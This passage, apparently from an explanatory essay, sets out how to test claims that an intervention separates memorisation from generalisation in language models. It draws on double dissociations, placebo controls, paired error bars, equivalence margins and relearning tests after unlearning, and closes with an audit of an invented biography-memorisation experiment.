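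Facts fit the division least well. A country's capital appears in thousands of documents, so the weights that hold it may be in constant use, while a little-known company's chief executive may appear in only a few. Labelling both as "memory" in an experiment groups a widely shared pattern with something closer to a memorised example.

Whether arithmetic counts as reasoning or recitation depends on the definition. Hong and colleagues count GSM8K as reasoning because its problems require several steps. In the curvature study, arithmetic behaves more like recitation because it relies on directions that most text hardly uses. A method of addition can rely on such directions and still work on sums the model has never seen, so neither result shows that the model memorised its answers. Testing that would require removing particular sums from the training data and checking whether the model can still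 do them.

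## How to test a claim of separation

Changes to training and edits to finished networks can both appear to separate memorisation from generalisation, whether in behaviour, in location or by removal. For testing, these three senses become four claims, because an experimenter first has to show that recall changed at all. Each claim takes more evidence than the one before:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
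|---|---|
| Changed recall: the intervention makes the model recall more or less | The gap between seen and matched unseen examples changes by more than it varies between ordinary training runs |
| Selective change: recall changes and other abilities do not | Performance on unseen examples and on a broad set of other tests stays within a margin chosen in advance |
| Separate location: recall has a part of the network to itself | Disabling that part removes recall and spares other abilities, and the rest of the network holds no recoverable copy |
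| Clean removal: someone can remove the content without loss | The edited model keeps its other abilities and behaves like one that never trained on the content, even after rewording and a little retraining |

Content can be removed cleanly even if it has no separate location in the weights, because the model can be retrained from scratch without it. But clean removal from a finished model usually depends on a separate location, because whoever deletes the content has to know which weights to change.

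### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists, who use the effects of brain injuries to study how the mind works, have long inferred separate locations from selective changes. Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, discusses an example from the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. Patients with damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, find it harder to tell things apart by sight. If they can still do so by touch, they show a single dissociation. The temporal lobes might then serve vision and not touch, or the visual task might just be more vulnerable to damage there. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare this to a knee injury that leaves someone able to walk but not run, even though both use the same joint.

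Word-for-word recall may be more sensitive to general damage than other abilities are. Suppose such damage lowers a model's probability of producing each memorised token from 0.99 to 0.90. The chance of reciting 50 tokens in a row drops from about 61% to 0.5%, while the model's score on a multiple-choice test might hardly change. A large loss of recitation with a small loss elsewhere is therefore weak evidence that the damage affected a mechanism specific to memorisation.

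In 1955 Teuber proposed looking for a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who shows the reverse pattern. This is called a double dissociation, and it can't easily be explained by one task being more vulnerable to damage than the other. Davies distinguishes two questions that such evidence can help answer: whether an ability depends on a given area and no other, and whether that area serves only that ability. For memory to have its own store, both must be true. Davies also stresses that a double dissociation doesn't prove that separate components exist, and supports them only if no other explanation fits the evidence as well.

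### A double dissociation in one network

*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) presents such an alternative explanation, based on a neural network from *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993). The network learned to read 40 words aloud, half concrete ("tart") and half abstract ("tact"). Signals pass from the letters through a layer of intermediate units to units that represent features of meaning, and from there to the sounds. Clean-up units, connected to the meaning units in both directions, correct errors by pulling an imprecise meaning towards that of a known word. Concrete words have more features of meaning than abstract ones.

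Plaut and Shallice cut random connections in one place at a time and averaged the results over 50 attempts:

| Damage | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of connections from letters to intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 70% of connections from meaning units to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

Damaging the direct path from the letters and damaging the clean-up loop each impaired performance on both concrete and abstract words, but in opposite proportions, even though no part of the network is reserved for either kind. Concrete words have many features that the clean-up loop can use, so they survive damage to the direct path better. Damage to the loop affects abstract words less because they get little help from it.

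Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replies that the two damaged places contribute unequally to the two kinds of word, so the dispute is partly about what to call a module. Bullinaria also warns that in small networks a single hidden neuron can matter so much that random damage produces dissociations in any direction. The double dissociations disappeared in simulations with larger networks, where regular items survived damage better than irregular ones. Plaut's network had only ten units in each hidden and clean-up layer, although the explanation based on the clean-up loop doesn't obviously depend on size.

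Bullinaria's exception to this rule matters more for memorisation. If irregular items appear much more often in training than regular ones, general damage to a large network with no modules can still produce a strong double dissociation. Experimenters often train a model many times on the text they want it to memorise, so a difference between memorised and general content may be due to how often each appeared in training.

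Chance can also produce a double dissociation. Malharin and colleagues took 100 copies of a simpler network with no hidden layer and cut random connections between letters and meanings. This usually harmed abstract words more than concrete ones, but at every level of damage some copies showed the reverse. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes apparent dissociations in another network as the tails of a bell curve. Anyone who picks the two most contrasting runs out of many can find a double dissociation, so experimenters should report every run.

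McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, give the closest parallel to memorisation, because they intervened in training. They taught one network to form English past tenses, both regular ones that follow a rule, such as "liked", and exceptions. Without interference, it got every verb right. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it got 75% of regular verbs and 22% of exceptions right. When they instead hid the regular ending 60% of the times it appeared in training, it got 38% of regular verbs and 97% of exceptions right. The network uses the same system for both kinds of verb, although someone who saw only these scores might conclude that it normally uses separate systems.

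A double dissociation counts strongly against the idea that one ability is just more fragile than the other, but it doesn't show that the two abilities are in different parts of the network. To show that, researchers have to examine the network itself. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, switched off one hidden unit at a time in networks trained on logic problems. Without one of these units, a network failed only on "if … then" problems. But when they examined what the unit responded to, they found that it also detected "not both … and", which the behavioural test had missed.

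### Interventions that change several things at once

An intervention meant to change memorisation usually changes other things as well. Philosophers of causation call such interventions fat-handed, a term *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) uses in discussing how the parts of a mechanism relate to the whole. Zhang and Emami attribute any difference between their Memory Dial models to memorisation pressure, because the architecture, data and training settings were the same. But these controls can't rule out side effects of the sharpened loss itself, such as faster learning or greater confidence in general.

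A placebo control tests for such side effects, as the reshuffled labels did for the random-label penalty. For Memory Dial, an experimenter could sharpen the loss only on ordinary text and keep the standard loss for the inserted questions. If accuracy on the inserted questions still rose, extra pressure to memorise them could not be the reason. The opposite run, which sharpens the loss only on the inserted questions, would show how much of the effect remains when the rest of training is unchanged.

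Testing a model on matched unseen text helps distinguish a change in recall from a general change in prediction, but only if scores on that text can both rise and fall. If the model already does no better than chance on unseen questions, a stable score on them isn't evidence that the intervention did no damage.

Tests of other abilities should include some close to the removed content. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared 12 unlearning methods on the target text, on text from the same field whose content the model should keep, and on unrelated text. In one test, the method RMU removed hazardous biology and computer-security knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B. Perplexity rose about 10,000-fold on the target text and about 100-fold on the related text, but stayed the same on general Wikipedia text. Testing only on general text would have made the change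 look selective.

Measurements of a model's internals need controls too. Two other methods in that comparison left perplexity unchanged on all three kinds of text, but the estimated curvature of the loss shifted by 22 to 27%. Much of this shift is probably noise in the estimate, and measuring the original model twice would show how much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test on two samples from the same model. The method it adapts also included positive controls, which use changes already known to have an effect to check that the test can detect an effect.

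### When "no significant drop" means little

A test uses only some of the questions it could have asked, so its score is an estimate. For *n* independent questions and an accuracy of *p*, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, as

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

At 50% accuracy, this is 7.1 percentage points for 50 questions and 1.6 for 950, the numbers of seen and unseen questions per benchmark in Memory Dial. If researchers compare two models using only their overall scores, the errors combine:

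standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

With 950 questions per model, the standard error of the difference in scores is 2.3 points, so the 95% interval extends about 4.5 points either side of the observed difference. With 50 questions, it extends about 20 points either side. Even with 950 questions, a real drop of 3 points would be statistically significant only about a quarter of the time, so failing to find a significant drop doesn't show that there was no drop. *evalci* (2026) notes that, in model comparisons generally, a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise.

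To show that an ability survived, the experimenter must set an equivalence margin before anyone sees the results. This margin is the largest change that would still be negligible for the purpose at hand. With a margin of 2 points, the two models count as equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for their difference in score lies between −2 and +2. An interval of ±4.5 would fail this test even if the two scores were identical.

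Pairing helps a great deal here. Both models answer the same questions, and the analysis uses the difference on each question instead of the two averages. Two models that share most of their training tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, and this shared variation cancels out. In Miller's formula, *r* is the correlation between their scores:

paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B)

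Suppose that, on a 950-question test, an intervention makes a model fail 26 questions it used to get right and answer 22 correctly that it used to get wrong. The net change is −0.4 points, and the paired 95% interval runs from about −1.9 to +1.0, which is just inside the margin. Without pairing, an interval of ±2 points would require about 4,800 questions. If the models differ on only 5% of questions, pairing reduces this to about 480. Both numbers are minimums because they assume an observed difference of zero.

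Averaging several answers to each question also reduces noise. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each one four times halves the variance of the score. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), combining pairing with averaging can detect differences several times smaller than comparing single scores can.

Ten passages from one novel, or five questions about one article, are not independent, and treating them as if they were makes results look more precise than they are. Miller found that accounting for this dependence roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. These standard errors also treat the trained models as fixed. A claim about a training method needs several training runs, since one run might have gone unusually well.

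To establish selectivity, the experimenter has to test whether the change on seen questions differs from the change on unseen ones. It isn't enough that the first is significant and the second isn't. Looking at all the results together also helps. In Memory Dial, unseen accuracy fell in 22 of 30 comparisons. If falls and rises were equally likely and independent, at least 22 falls would occur less than 1% of the time. The comparisons aren't independent, because the models answered the same questions, but the pattern suggests there may be a real loss too small for any single comparison to detect.

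### Whether removed content comes back

A model may stop producing content it still stores. One way to check is to fine-tune the edited model briefly and test for the content again. How to interpret the result depends on the fine-tuning text.

The clearest evidence comes from fine-tuning on harmless text that doesn't contain the answers, because the model can't have learned them from it. *BLUR* (2025) describes models that had unlearned biosecurity knowledge from medical articles and regained some of it after fine-tuning on general-purpose data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) sets out the appropriate comparison, which is to give the same fine-tuning to a model retrained without the content. That model should not recover it. The experimenter should also track general accuracy, because an edit may have damaged the model so badly that fine-tuning on almost anything improves all its answers.

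A harder test is to retrain the model on part of the removed content and then question it on the rest. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrained an edited model on two of five forgotten topics. On the other three, the model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 training steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000. This is a fairly good result, although with only 60 questions, the 95% interval around the final score of 15% is about 8 to 26%. An earlier method designed to resist relearning did much worse, and its score returned to 58%.

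Any model would learn the removed content if fine-tuned on all of it, so only the speed of recovery is informative. *BLADE* (2026) reports that a single pass through the forgotten data weakened both its own method and a competing one. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) slowed recovery more than several older methods but fell short of retraining without the data.

The other check is to reword the prompts. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, for instance, includes questions that paraphrase the training data. If a model fails on the original question but answers a paraphrase, the intervention has blocked a particular wording and left the fact in place. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to prevent verbatim copying. Paraphrases of the same question should count as a group in the statistics, since a model that knows the fact will probably answer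 most of them.

### Auditing an invented experiment

Suppose a team wants to show that a language model can keep repeated text in a reserved pool of neurons. They write 800 biographies of invented people, choose 400 at random, and include each of these 20 times in the training data. The pool is active only while the model trains on the biographies, and the team switches it off afterwards. They also train a reference model without any of the biographies. Every biography question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. The team sets an equivalence margin of 2 points in advance. One run gives these results, and two more runs give similar ones:

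| Test | Pool on | Pool off | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen biographies (400 questions) | 92% | 31% | 25% |
| The same questions, reworded | 85% | 42% | 25% |
| Unseen biographies (400 questions) | 26% | 25% | 25% |
| General knowledge (950 questions) | 50.2% | 49.8% | 50.1% |
| Questions about a text in the prompt (1,000 questions) | 84.4% | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Half of the seen biographies, after fine-tuning on the other half (200 questions) | – | 58% | 27% |

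In a placebo run, the pool is active for randomly chosen texts instead of the biographies. Switching the pool off lowers accuracy on seen biographies only from 91% to 88%.

Switching off the pool changes recall, reducing the gap between seen and unseen biographies from 66 points to 6. The random choice of biographies rules out a difference in difficulty, and the placebo shows that the effect depends on which texts used the pool.

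It also shows that the change was selective, at least for the abilities tested. The paired intervals are −1.9 to +1.0 for general knowledge and −1.6 to +0.8 for reading, both within the margin. The unseen biographies provide no evidence of selectivity, because the model was already guessing on them. The team should still test knowledge of real people's lives, the ability most likely to suffer.

The experiment does not establish a separate location for the biographies. The pool seems to serve little else, but some of the biographical information is stored outside it. With the pool off, the model answers 42% of the reworded questions, and fine-tuning on half of the biographies restores much of its knowledge of the other half. The model can't infer those facts from the fine-tuning data, because the people are invented independently. Practice with the question format doesn't explain the recovery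 either, because the reference model had the same practice and reached only 27%.

The claim of clean removal fails for the same reason. Inspecting the neurons outside the pool might show where the rest of the content is, but the team would have to check every layer, because suppressing memorisation in one layer can shift it to others. If they then deleted more neurons and general accuracy fell, they would need to check whether brief training on unrelated text restored it, because the fall might only mean that the surviving neurons had adapted to working with the deleted ones. For now, the team can claim that the pool controls most of the recall and that switching it off does no measurable harm to two other abilities, but not that switching it off deletes the biographies.
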